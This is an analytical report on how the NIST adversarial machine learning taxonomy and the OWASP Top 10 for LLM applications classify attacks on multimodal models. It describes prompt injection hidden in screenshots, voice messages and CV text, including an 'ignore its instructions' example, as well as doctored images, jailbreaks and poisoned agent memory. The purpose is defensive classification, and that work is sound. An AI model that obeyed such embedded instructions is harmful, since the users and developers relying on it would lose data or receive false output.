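# Do security threat taxonomies fit the failures of multimodal generative models?

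## What is a multimodal generative model, and what is a threat taxonomy for?

A multimodal generative model is an AI model that produces new content and handles more than one modality, or kind of data, such as text, images, audio or video. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for example, can answer a typed question about a photograph. A threat taxonomy sorts attacks, weaknesses or risks into named categories. Security teams use these taxonomies to plan tests and record what went wrong, and regulators borrow their terms. The best-known ones for AI are the adversarial machine learning taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the software-security organisation OWASP, and ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks that the non-profit MITRE maintains. Most of their categories grew out of work on text chatbots or on image classifiers, which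 assign a label to a picture, whereas some multimodal generative models can read a screenshot, listen to a caller and answer aloud.

### How a model takes in pictures and sound

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The network's layers then update each vector using information from the others, until the model can predict the next token. For the model to process images or audio, developers have to turn pixels and sound waves into vectors that the same layers can use.

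*A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual design, which has three parts. An encoder, a separate network for images or audio, converts the picture or recording into a sequence of vectors. A projector converts those vectors into the format the language model expects. The language model then processes them together with the typed text and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), all as a single sequence of vectors.

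*Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (Ogata and Nakashima, 2026) describes two designs that are more integrated. One turns a picture into discrete codes, which sit in the model's input stream much as words do. The other drops the encoder, as Google's open model Gemma-4 12B does. According to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-4 12B cuts an image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and sound into windows of 40 milliseconds. A single linear transformation then maps each piece to a vector of 3,840 numbers, the same length as a text token's vector.

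A model without a separate encoder still blends the modalities gradually. Harwath and colleagues fed Gemma the same speech recordings while changing the accompanying text and picture. The model's internal representation of the speech hardly changed through the first 12 of 48 layers, with a similarity well above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then drifted. Ogata and Nakashima used a simple classifier to identify the subject of an image (one of 31 concepts) from Gemma's internal vectors. It was right 8.4% of the time at the input and 95.5% at layer 21. So the model builds something like an encoder within its own layers, which leaves a defender no separate component whose output they can inspect.

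Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the whole process as three steps. For inputs $X_1, \dots, X_n$, one per modality,

$$Z_i = E_i(X_i), \qquad Z_{\text{joint}} = f(Z_1, \dots, Z_n), \qquad Y = g(Z_{\text{joint}}).$$

Here $E_i$ encodes each modality, $f$ fuses the results and $g$ generates the output $Y$. An attacker can target any of these steps by fooling one encoder, disrupting the fusion, or exploiting the generator's ability to follow instructions. The output can be multimodal too. *AR-Omni* (2026) presents a model that generates text, images and speech from one token stream with one decoder, although most systems still add specialist components for this. Output checks therefore have to cover the same range of formats as input checks.

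### Why a text filter can miss an instruction in a picture

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a screenshot of a web page, and small type on the page tells the assistant to forward the user's emails. A filter that checks only text finds a harmless request for a summary, because the instruction to forward the emails never exists as a text string that the filter could check. The model receives the picture as vectors, can read the small type, and may act on it. *Render Before Reading* (2026) lists web pages, natural images and the screenshots that computer-using agents take as places where written instructions can hijack a model.

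A model might obey a stray line for a reason that predates multimodality. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Database software can keep commands and data strictly apart, but a language model only predicts the next token from everything before it, so the hidden sentence can influence the output in a similar way to the recruiter's request. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of the NIST taxonomy, also attribute the problem to instructions and data reaching the model through one channel. In a multimodal model, pictures and sound can enter through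 that channel too.

It is less clear whether images work better for attackers than typed text. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark, warns that a model may scrutinize words in an image less than the same words typed. *Render Before Reading* proposes converting untrusted documents into images as a defence. Its premise is that developers teach models to follow instructions almost entirely with text examples, so instructions in an image should have less influence. These positions are compatible because images could help an attacker who wants forbidden content, if the model refuses less reliably, and still hinder one who wants to give the model orders, if it also obeys less reliably.

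Extracting the words from a picture before filtering would catch the screenshot. It would miss an example in *OmniGuard* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), where a user types "I want to fly" alongside a photograph of a person standing on a rooftop. The text and the photograph are each harmless alone, but together they suggest suicide. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GuardReasoner-Omni* that transcribing speech discards tone, urgency and background noise, and that checking a video frame by frame misses danger that lies in the order of events.

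In their comparison of guard models, which screen inputs and outputs for harm, fourteen text-only configurations have no scores for images, video or audio. Llama Guard 4 12B, which accepts images, had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, out of 100) of about 63 on text and 39 on images. The 7-billion-parameter guard that the researchers built for all four modalities scored 82 on text, 92 on images, 81 on video and 86 on audio. A broader filter clearly helps, but a fixed benchmark does not test it against a determined attacker who adapts to it. There is also less evidence on audio than on images and video. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues characterise in detail, 58 involve image or video inputs and 9 involve audio.

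### Attack, misuse and failure

In an attack on the model, someone makes it behave in a way its developer or user did not intend. The oldest of the standard terms is the adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model misreads it. In a classic case, small changes to the pixels of a panda photograph lead a classifier to label it a gibbon. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

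$$\max_{\delta} \; L(F(X+\delta),\, Y_{\text{true}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon,$$

where $F$ is the model, $L$ measures how far its output lies from the correct one, and $\epsilon$ caps the size of the change so that people do not notice it.

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. It is direct if the user supplies it and indirect if it arrives in outside content, as with the CV. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid. These terms overlap. An invisible pixel pattern that makes a model follow a stranger's command is an adversarial example because of how it is made and a prompt injection because of what it does. If the command asks for forbidden content, the pattern is also a jailbreak.

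Published definitions do not settle the overlap between jailbreaks and prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes prompt injection as manipulating the *text* instructions that a system receives. Taken literally, this definition excludes an instruction in a photograph.

Misuse is the use of a model's working abilities to cause harm, whether or not anyone defeats a safeguard. Marchal and colleagues collected 191 cases from media reports between January 2023 and March 2024, and in nearly nine out of ten the perpetrators exploited the tools' normal capabilities. In one of these cases, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. The team found only two cases of people compromising a system outside research demonstrations.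 As the researchers acknowledge, the press is more likely to notice a fake politician than a jailbreak, so the true share of attacks on the systems themselves is probably higher. The sample also predates most of the use of models as agents.

A model can fail without an adversary, for example by giving wrong medical advice that a patient relies on. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses this example to distinguish safety, which covers accidental harm, from security, which covers deliberate harm. Vassilev and colleagues leave flaws such as inaccuracy out of scope when no adversary is involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists malfunctions separately from malicious use and the systemic risks of widespread deployment.

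The NIST taxonomy includes misuse only when someone circumvents a technical restriction, which it calls misuse enablement. It therefore covers a fraudster who jailbreaks a voice generator to imitate a company director, but not one who imitates the director with an unrestricted generator, even though the company loses the same money. The distinction makes sense because the jailbreak gives the developer a broken safeguard to repair, while the second case needs a different remedy, such as a new safeguard or a bank that calls back before paying.

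### What different schemes sort

Security taxonomies don't all classify the same kind of thing, so their entries for a single event, such as the CV with the hidden sentence, can differ widely.

| What the scheme sorts | Question behind it | Entry for the CV case |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goals | What did the attacker want? | Integrity violation: the system gives the output the attacker wants |
| Attacker steps | How did the attacker proceed? | Plant an instruction in a document that the model will read |
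| Weaknesses | What made it possible? | The model does not separate instructions from data |
| Ranked risks | What should developers deal with first? | Prompt injection, first on the OWASP list |
| Harms | Who lost what? | A better applicant misses an interview |

The NIST taxonomy is organized mainly by the attacker's goals, ATLAS by the steps of an attack, and OWASP by a ranking of risks. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) compare the three but sort attacks by technical method, because they find that the same attack appears under several of NIST's goals.

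A case that fits badly may therefore belong in a different kind of scheme. For example, a list of application vulnerabilities does not include the $25 million video call, and this is not a flaw in the list. But a company that uses one scheme as its whole checklist will have the same gaps as that scheme, even if the scope statement lists them.

### Four tests of fit

A taxonomy passes the coverage test if every case fits a category. This is the easiest test to pass trivially, since a category named "other" covers everything. A fair test counts only cases within the taxonomy's stated scope.

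Separation means that cases needing different fixes get different labels. For example, an attacker can hide a command in an image as an invisible pixel pattern or print it there in words. Text extraction followed by an ordinary filter may stop the printed command but will not stop the pixel pattern. If both are labeled only "prompt injection", an engineer cannot tell from the label what to repair.

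Agreement means that two analysts working separately choose the same label. Duplicate categories make this harder. Kiribuchi and colleagues note that NIST's entries for indirect prompt injection and for misaligned outputs describe the same attacks in terms of different objectives, and that model poisoning (tampering with the model itself) has three identifiers. Jain and colleagues, who sort by the attacker's main objective, concede that objectives overlap and place one work in two families. Marchal and colleagues had two authors review each report independently, then discuss disagreements until they reached consensus. That is a sensible way to build a dataset, but analysts at different companies don't have that discussion, so a shared taxonomy should be judged on agreement before discussion.

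Raw agreement flatters a scheme, because two people who label at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two analysts label 100 incidents as either prompt injection or jailbreak. They both choose prompt injection for 55 and jailbreak for 25, and disagree on the other 20, so observed agreement is 0.80. The first analyst used "prompt injection" 60 times and the second 70 times, so chance agreement is 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.54. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57.

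If the invented numbers were changed so that each analyst called 90 of the 100 incidents prompt injection, and their ten jailbreaks never coincided, they would still agree on 80 cases. But chance agreement would rise to 0.82, and kappa would fall to about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. When one label covers most cases, analysts can reach high raw agreement without any shared idea of where that label's boundary lies. This form of kappa also assumes one label per case. If a scheme allows several, analysts can compute kappa separately for each label, as a yes-or-no choice.

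A taxonomy is stable if its labels keep their meaning from one edition to the next. Suppose a new edition moved commands in images from "evasion" (the older name for attacks that feed adversarial examples to a deployed model) to "prompt injection". A company's yearly count of injections would jump even if attackers did nothing different. Stability conflicts with coverage, because a taxonomy that never changes its categories cannot make room for a new kind of attack. Publishers can ease the conflict by keeping old identifiers fixed, giving new meanings new numbers, and recording which entries replaced which.

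## How does the NIST taxonomy treat images, audio and video?

The current NIST taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2 E2025 (March 2025), mostly sorts attacks without regard to modality. Images, audio and video appear in its chapter on classifiers and in a short passage on open problems, but they have no categories of their own. That choice is easier to defend than it first looks, but it leaves some attacks on multimodal generative models without a clear label.

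### Two taxonomies in one document

Vassilev and colleagues present separate taxonomies for predictive AI, which assigns labels or estimates numbers, and generative AI, which produces content. In both, they classify attacks by life-cycle stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model, to black-box, where the attacker can do little more than send inputs and look at the outputs.

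| | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goals | Availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise | The same, plus misuse enablement |
| What the attacker may control | Training data, the model, test data, source code, queries | Training data, the model, queries, outside resources such as web pages |
| Main attack classes | Evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks | Poisoning, direct prompting, indirect prompt injection |
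| Distinct attack numbers in the index | 15 | 13 |

An availability attack disrupts other people's access to the system, an integrity attack makes it produce what the attacker wants, and a privacy attack leaks restricted information. The table separates predictive AI from generative AI, but Vassilev and colleagues note that people also use generative models for predictive tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. The same model can therefore belong in either half, depending on its task.

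The taxonomy's scope is deliberately narrow. It leaves out flaws that appear without an adversary and conventional hacking of the platform a model runs on, and it gives no advice on how much risk an organisation should accept. NIST describes the guidance as voluntary and says the document creates no legal standard, requirement or defence.

NIST has been revising this material since 2019, when Tabassi, Burns and colleagues drafted a predecessor, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, with MITRE. On its release page for the 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST promised yearly updates. It posted a corrected file in April 2025 and flagged an error on the first page of the index in June.

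On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a larger revision, SP 2400-102 E2026, about "SI" (Super Intelligence) systems. It concentrates on attacks on agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) and adds a separate index for them. Comments close on 18 December 2026, so the March 2025 edition is still the latest final version.

The draft has the same title, broad hierarchy and keywords as the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues. The 2023 edition by Vassilev and colleagues included "data modality" among its keywords, but both later documents omit it. Keywords are weak evidence, but these don't suggest that NIST is making modality more central.

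### What a NISTAML number identifies

The main new feature of the 2025 edition is an index of numbered entries. Two-digit numbers mark goals: NISTAML.01 is availability, .02 integrity, .03 privacy and .04 misuse. The exception is .05, supply chain attacks, which are a route into a system. The 23 three-digit numbers mark particular attacks, five of which appear in both halves.

NIST wants other people to use its index numbers. Cisco, two of whose employees helped write the taxonomy, says the index makes it easier for outside documents to cite particular techniques. In slides on the new edition, Vassilev says companies could also build compliance-checking products on it. For these uses, each number should have a meaning on its own.

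Prompt injection, NISTAML.018, is a broad category that appears in the generative index under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Indirect prompt injection has a separate number, NISTAML.015, and appears under all of these except misuse. Vassilev and colleagues repeat entries on purpose, because an attacker can use one technique for different goals. For example, someone who types a crafted message into a chatbot may want it to produce forbidden content, reveal its hidden system prompt or run a database command.

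These cases need different repairs, which is a problem for separation. For a stolen system prompt, NIST describes software that checks the model's answer for strings that overlap with the prompt. That check does not stop forbidden content, so developers rely on safety training and on input and output filters. If the model can run database commands, the surest repair is to limit what it may do. An engineer who receives a report labelled only ".018" cannot tell from the label which repair to start with.

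Recording the goal as well solves part of the problem. The pair .03 and .018 suggests a stolen prompt, while .04 and .018 suggests a jailbreak. But no pair shows whether the attack used a typed, printed or spoken sentence or a pattern of pixels. The generative index also has 20 attack entries but only 13 distinct numbers, so an analyst who adds up the totals for each goal could count the same event several times.

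The labels are also inconsistent within the document. The index labels .018 "prompt injection", but the section with that number is about direct prompting attacks, a wider class that covers any attack by the system's main user. That class includes direct prompt injection and also jailbreaks, which have no number of their own. The body text uses two more numbers, .016 and .017, for indirect injections that make a system unavailable or waste its time, but the index omits both. Two careful analysts could therefore label the same event differently if one worked from the index and the other from the text.

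### Where modality comes in

In Section 2.1.5, on data modality, Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy of attacks on predictive AI is independent of modality. They then list the kinds of data that researchers have attacked most often: images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tables. The list describes past research more than it classifies inputs. For example, cybersecurity data is not really one modality, as they acknowledge in a footnote, because it can combine records from networks, computers and programs.

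The NIST taxonomy's examples of evasion show how much an attacker's method depends on the format. Tiny, calculated changes work well on pixels, whose values vary almost continuously, and on sound. Researchers have made recordings nearly identical to the originals that a speech recogniser transcribes as any sentence they choose. In video, an attacker can alter a few frames or all of them.

Text is harder to alter because words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, and the altered sentence must still mean the same to a human reader. Altered network traffic must still work as network traffic, and two research teams found that methods developed for continuous data often produce examples that could not exist there. NIST's categories are therefore independent of modality, which is all NIST claims, but the methods within them are not.

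The generative half has no counterpart to section 2.1.5. Vassilev and colleagues mention in that half that prompt injection and prompt extraction are "also relevant to multimodal and text-to-image models". But the manual prompting techniques they describe are all verbal, including role-play, Morse code, translation into a less common language and telling the model to begin with an agreement. The list doesn't cover how a road sign or a voice message could carry an injection.

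Multimodal models get their own subsection, 4.2.3, in the closing chapter on unsolved problems, but it has no NISTAML number. Vassilev and colleagues report that combining modalities does not automatically make a model harder to fool, although each modality could serve as a check on the others. Without extra work by the developers, an attacker can still compromise the model by altering only one modality, even when the others contain correct information.

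The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct answers. This becomes expensive with several modalities, because an attacker could alter any combination of them. With $k$ modalities the number of combinations is

$$2^k - 1,$$

which is 3 for images and text but 15 for images, text, audio and video. Researchers have also found efficient ways to attack several modalities at once. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that a defence built only around single-modality attacks is unlikely to hold.

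That warning is plausible, but the evidence behind it is old. At least four of the five robustness studies cited in the subsection date from 2017 to 2022, and one of them tested an attack on an image-captioning system. The studies show that adding a modality does not automatically make a model safer, but they cannot show how often today's assistants fail, or whether a model that follows spoken and written instructions fails in new ways. The glossary is also dated. It defines multimodal models by human senses "such as vision and touch", which fits a robot better than a chatbot that reads screenshots.

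### Is a doctored photograph evasion or prompt injection?

NIST lists evasion (NISTAML.022) and its black-box version (NISTAML.025) only in its index for predictive AI. It defines evasion as creating adversarial examples whose *classification* the attacker can change. A vision-language model takes in pictures and text, answers in text, and does not have to choose from a fixed set of classes. A photograph with an imperceptible pixel pattern is still an adversarial example, but the index for generative AI has no number for it.

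NIST has not been consistent about whether evasion applies to generative systems. Its release page lists evasion among the attacks on them, but the taxonomy's introduction lists only poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. The evasion chapter is in the half of the taxonomy on predictive AI, yet it describes a jailbreak of a chatbot, which is a generative model. The attacker draws a forbidden word as ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot gives harmful information that it would have refused to give if the word had been typed normally.

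Sections 3.1 to 3.3 suggest a reasonable answer, though NIST never states it. Vassilev and colleagues begin the generative half by noting that many types of attack on predictive AI, such as model extraction (the theft of information about a model's design or parameters), also apply to generative AI. Model extraction is also missing from the generative index, although the chapter discusses it at some length, so an attack's absence from the index is weak evidence that the chapter omits it.

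The predictive AI half of the NIST taxonomy uses the term "testing data control" for an attacker's ability to alter a model's input. The generative AI half drops this term. It lists query access, which means sending inputs to the model, and resource control, which means changing material that the model will read. Together, these cover the obvious ways for a doctored photograph to reach a model, since an attacker can either upload it or place it in material that the model will read.

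The definition of a direct prompting attack doesn't require text either. It requires that the attacker be the main user and act through query access. The techniques include optimisation-based attacks, which use gradients or another search method to find an input that causes a chosen behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues compare these to evasion. So .018 covers a user who uploads a doctored photograph to get forbidden content, with misuse as the goal, and .015 covers a stranger who posts a picture with a command hidden in its pixels.

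The gap is smaller than the index suggests. It concerns pictures that contain no instructions but cause a generative model to misinterpret what they show. For example, a seller could doctor a product photograph, without adding any instructions, so that a shopping assistant describes a fake watch as genuine. The shopper, who is the main user, has done nothing wrong.

If the assistant answered only "genuine" or "fake", an analyst could call this a predictive task and choose .022. If it wrote a paragraph, the safest label would be .02, the general one for an integrity violation. The index lists .027 for misaligned outputs, but the text uses that number for attacks through indirect prompt injection. The label would then depend on the length of the answer, which is odd because the seller, the pixels and the loss to the shopper are the same.

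The choice also affects which defences readers find, because NIST designed the index to lead them from attacks to defences. An engineer who looks up evasion finds adversarial training, formal verification (a mathematical proof of how the model behaves) and randomised smoothing, which takes the model's most likely answer across many noisy copies of an input. All three reduce accuracy or add computing time, but they were built for altered inputs such as images.

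Under direct prompting, the same engineer finds advice to put tags around the user's text, check for improbable wording, or paraphrase the prompt. None of these would remove a pattern from a photograph. Other entries, such as safety training and limits on what the system can do, could help with any modality. One defence, SmoothLLM, adapts randomised smoothing to prompts by combining the answers to many slightly altered copies of the prompt. But the defences with the longest record against doctored photographs are listed elsewhere, so a team that files such a photograph under .018 and reads only that section will miss them.

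### The case for ignoring modality

NIST comes closest to arguing for neutrality in its discussion of misuse, where Vassilev and colleagues observe that developers restrict different things but attackers often get around the restrictions in similar ways. They can therefore classify the attacks without listing every kind of misuse. One can extend this reasoning to modality, because attackers will still want to steal data or corrupt results, and will still need access to a model or to something it reads, whatever formats the next models accept.

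The history of evasion supports this, since the category did not need replacing when attacks spread to new types of data. In 2004 researchers described adversarial examples against text-based spam filters. About a decade later others applied the same idea to image classifiers, and then to speech recognition and video.

The NIST taxonomy also covers attacks that use no mathematics. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face recognition service that US state agencies used to verify people claiming unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed it photographs and videos of someone else. A taxonomy organized by input format would put these attempts in separate categories, even though the attackers had the same goal and the service faced the same problem.

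Modality categories would also be unwieldy. Crossing the 13 generative attack numbers with the 15 combinations of four modalities would give 195 entries, most of them probably empty, and a fifth modality would raise the total to 403. Analysts would also have to agree on whether a screenshot of an email counts as an image or as text. Modality-neutral categories help with coverage, avoid that disagreement, and can stay the same from one edition to the next.

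This is a good argument for leaving modality out of the goals. It is weaker for the numbered attacks, because those are supposed to lead to defences, which do depend on modality. NIST already gives black-box evasion a separate number from ordinary evasion, even though the goal is the same, because the attacker knows less and so needs other methods. A command hidden in pixels and a command typed in plain English differ at least as much, but both can be classified as .018.

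## Where does the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications put attacks through images and sound?

OWASP puts most attacks through images and sound under prompt injection, the first entry on its list, which covers commands that arrive as typed text, a screenshot or a voice message. OWASP named images and audio in that entry in the August 2026 edition, though it had already warned about cross-modal attacks in the previous one. It widened the entry instead of adding a multimodal one. That was reasonable for a list of ten priorities, but it leaves engineers with one label for attacks that need quite different defences.

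### A ranking of ten

An LLM application is software built around a language model, such as a customer-service chatbot together with its database and tools. The OWASP list therefore includes weaknesses that no change to the model would fix. OWASP says the project aims to identify, document and raise awareness of the most critical security risks. Practitioners' votes make up three-quarters of each entry's score, and incident records make up the rest.

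Ten entries can't cover everything, and OWASP doesn't suggest that they do. Its *Resources Library* includes a crosswalk, a table that matches categories across schemes, covering 51 vulnerabilities from four lists. Because the Top 10 is capped, adding an entry means removing an existing one or folding it into others. The 2025 edition added entries for leaked system prompts and for weaknesses in vector search. According to the software company Respan (2026), that edition also merged Model Theft into another entry and split Insecure Plugin Design between two.

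OWASP (2026) dates the current edition 3 August 2026. On 12 August, OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, according to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an overview on a Taiwanese developer site. The table below lists the 2026 entries in order. The examples in the last column are not OWASP's own.

| 2026 entry | What it covers | How a picture or recording could be involved |
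|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | A voice message contains a command to the assistant |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data reaches an unauthorised channel | An assistant reads out a card number from another customer's photograph |
| 3. Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs | An assistant that only needs to read email can also send it, so a command in a screenshot succeeds |
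| 4. Supply Chain | A model, adapter or platform from outside is compromised or is not what it claims to be | A downloaded image encoder contains malicious changes |
| 5. Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts data that the system learns from or retrieves | Doctored training photographs plant a hidden trigger |
| 6. Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use exhausts a service or its budget | An attacker submits hours of video for analysis |
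| 7. Misinformation | Wrong output looks credible enough to act on | A model misreads a scanned invoice and a payment system trusts the figure |
| 8. Hidden Context Exposure | Someone extracts instructions or other material that the application keeps out of sight | A question written in a picture gets the model to reveal its system prompt |
| 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in similarity search affect what the model reads | One customer's photographs turn up in another's search results |
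| 10. Improper Output Handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it | A chat window loads an image from an attacker's address, and the link carries stolen data |

When someone uses a picture or recording to steer the model, the main OWASP entry is Prompt Injection. But pictures and sound can turn up anywhere on the list, because OWASP sorts by what goes wrong in the application rather than by what the attacker sends. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the security company Invicti, mentions two of the less obvious places. It names multimodal requests among the things that multiply the cost of a single crafted input, which falls under Unbounded Consumption. It also reports that Improper Output Handling now covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in a model's answer.

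### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The 2025 edition, which OWASP published in November 2024, warned that multimodal AI brings its own prompt injection risks because attackers could exploit interactions between modalities. In one of its scenarios, which *Advanced Prompt Injection Techniques* (2024) reproduces, an attacker embeds a malicious prompt in an image that accompanies harmless text. When the model processes the two together, the hidden prompt changes its behaviour, which could lead to an unauthorised action or a leak of sensitive information.

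In the 2026 edition, the definition itself covers other modalities. Respan reports that the input can be the user's text, retrieved content, a tool's output, an image, audio, video, or the model's intermediate reasoning or persistent memory. The input doesn't have to be readable by people or visible on the screen. This definition clearly includes a command in a photograph, unlike the text-only definition that Marchal and colleagues use.

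An image with a hidden command could be classed as prompt injection under both the 2025 and 2026 editions, so Respan overstates the change when it describes cross-modal attacks as an addition in 2026. The new wording mostly helps people who read only the definition. A team that builds a voice assistant can now see that recordings are in scope, whereas the 2025 scenario involved only an image and text.

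The bigger change is that the 2026 entry also covers what happens after the model reads the image, including injections that persist in memory and agents that turn a manipulated answer into an action. Suppose a user uploads a photograph containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant saves that instruction to its long-term memory. The assistant could then follow it in a later conversation that contains no image. A filter on that day's uploads would find nothing, so the team would also have to inspect the assistant's memory.

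OWASP's broad definition of prompt injection also covers a case that the NIST taxonomy handles awkwardly, the doctored photograph that makes a shopping assistant describe a fake watch as genuine. The photograph contains no instruction, but it changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend, so it meets the literal definition. An analyst who associates prompt injection with commands might choose Misinformation instead, since the assistant has produced a credible wrong answer. Two analysts could therefore put the same photograph in different categories.

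The distinction between direct and indirect injection is harder to apply to images than to text. Respan defines an injection as direct if the user, or someone with the user's access, supplies the input, and as indirect if the model takes in outside content that the user neither wrote nor saw. A person who uploads a screenshot of a web page has supplied it and has presumably seen it, but may have missed a command in pale type in the corner. Indirect is the sensible label because the command came from a stranger, but it fits the definition only if "saw" is read as "noticed".

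### Why there is no multimodal entry

OWASP kept all ten risks from 2025, but renamed one and moved eight to new positions. It added several newer problems to existing entries. Cross-modal attacks went under Prompt Injection, and attacks that use fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to remove safety behaviour went under Data and Model Poisoning. Substituted model files went under Supply Chain, and insecure code from AI assistants went under Improper Output Handling.

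Respan reports two reasons. OWASP thought that thin new categories would fragment the list for no gain, and noted that the incidents behind these risks had occurred before the risks had a category. The second point is true but is a weak reason, because it applies to any risk that later received its own entry.

The first reason is stronger, partly because the list is limited to ten entries. A separate entry for multimodal injection would have pushed out another entry or forced OWASP to merge two others. It could also have split the votes for prompt injection between two versions of the same problem, making each look less urgent.

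There is also a technical case for a single entry. The security company Mend.io, in its own *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), supports the decision, arguing that anything reaching the model's context is untrusted input, whatever its format. Eric (2026), in *多模態注入* ("multimodal injection"), similarly argues that PNG, WAV and PDF are data formats, not ways of granting permission, so hiding a sentence in a picture does not make it more trustworthy.

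As with NIST's numbered attacks, the argument is weaker for repairs, and OWASP does sometimes separate attacks by how they work. Respan explains that Vector and Embedding Weaknesses differ from prompt injection because they exploit similarity search, often without any instructions in the retrieved content, and because the effective controls belong in the retrieval system. A pixel pattern with no readable text also exploits a different part of the system from a typed command. By that standard, such an attack has some claim to its own entry, although ranking it among the ten most critical risks would be harder to justify.

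### One label for different repairs

The chip maker NVIDIA distinguishes two forms of multimodal injection. In the traditional form, an attacker puts words in an image, perhaps on a T-shirt or a sign, and the model reads them as instructions. The second form, which NVIDIA's researchers have explored, uses no hidden text and relies on the way newer models process images and sound directly in their main reasoning layers. Extracting words from an image and running them through a text filter helps only against the traditional form.

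The right defence also depends on how the application handles a file. As Eric points out, one application sends a picture straight to the model, while another extracts its text first. Speech may go in as sound or as a transcript. A PDF can contribute its main text, tables, comments, metadata and attached files, so a company could filter the main text of every CV and still miss a command in the metadata. OWASP classes attacks through all of these routes as prompt injection, under the code LLM01, so a reader who sees only "passed LLM01" in a test report can't tell which routes the testers tried.

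Eric recommends asking separately whether the content reached the model, whether the model obeyed it, and whether anything happened that the developer had not allowed. Separating these questions matters more for pictures than for typed text, because a model that ignores a command in a blurred photograph may have resisted it or may have failed to read it. If the model failed to read it, a sharper photograph or a better vision model could make the same attack work.

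SC Media notes that multimodal injections can be especially difficult to block without interfering with legitimate uses. For example, an assistant that summarises scanned letters has to read words in images, and many of those letters will contain requests that a filter could mistake for an attack.

OWASP's main answer is to limit the damage. Its project leads advise developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that in practice this means restricting what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs (2026) that prompt injection had once seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful programmers can largely avoid,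 but that he now considers it unavoidable.

The best argument for OWASP's single label is that its drawbacks matter much less if the main defence is to limit what a fooled model can do. An assistant without permission to send email can't forward anyone's messages, whether the command was typed, spoken or hidden in an image.

But limits on actions don't help when the answer itself is harmful. The shopping assistant needs no special permissions to call a fake watch genuine, and a chatbot needs none to give a user forbidden instructions. To prevent these failures, developers still have to make the model or its filters better at handling the inputs that cause them, so they need to know what kind of input was responsible.

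A single entry with a single rank also hides differences in how well developers defend each modality. OWASP attributes the low number of recorded prompt injections to teams' efforts to stop them. Invicti, however, describes injection through images, audio and video as mostly undefended. If Invicti is right, OWASP's explanation may apply to text but not to images, audio or video.

The 2026 edition has an appendix that maps all ten risks to nine other frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, where an engineer might look for a more precise label. According to Invicti, the two NIST documents among them are the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, its companion for generative AI. NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, isn't one of the nine, so the appendix doesn't link OWASP's prompt injection entry directly to NIST's evasion entry and the defences listed there.

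### When an image hijacks an agent

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, and the 2026 LLM list is the first to draw an explicit boundary between the two. The LLM list covers a model that is a component inside an application. The agentic list applies once the model becomes an actor that can use tools, keep memory between sessions, and cause effects elsewhere.

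A screenshot can contain an instruction in small type for an assistant to forward the user's emails. If the assistant can only write summaries, the worst result is probably a bad summary, and the case belongs under Prompt Injection on the LLM list. If the assistant can send email and does so, the case falls under the agentic list. ASI01 on that list covers goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects what an agent is trying to do. If the assistant also saves the instruction for later, ASI06 (Memory and Context Poisoning) applies too.

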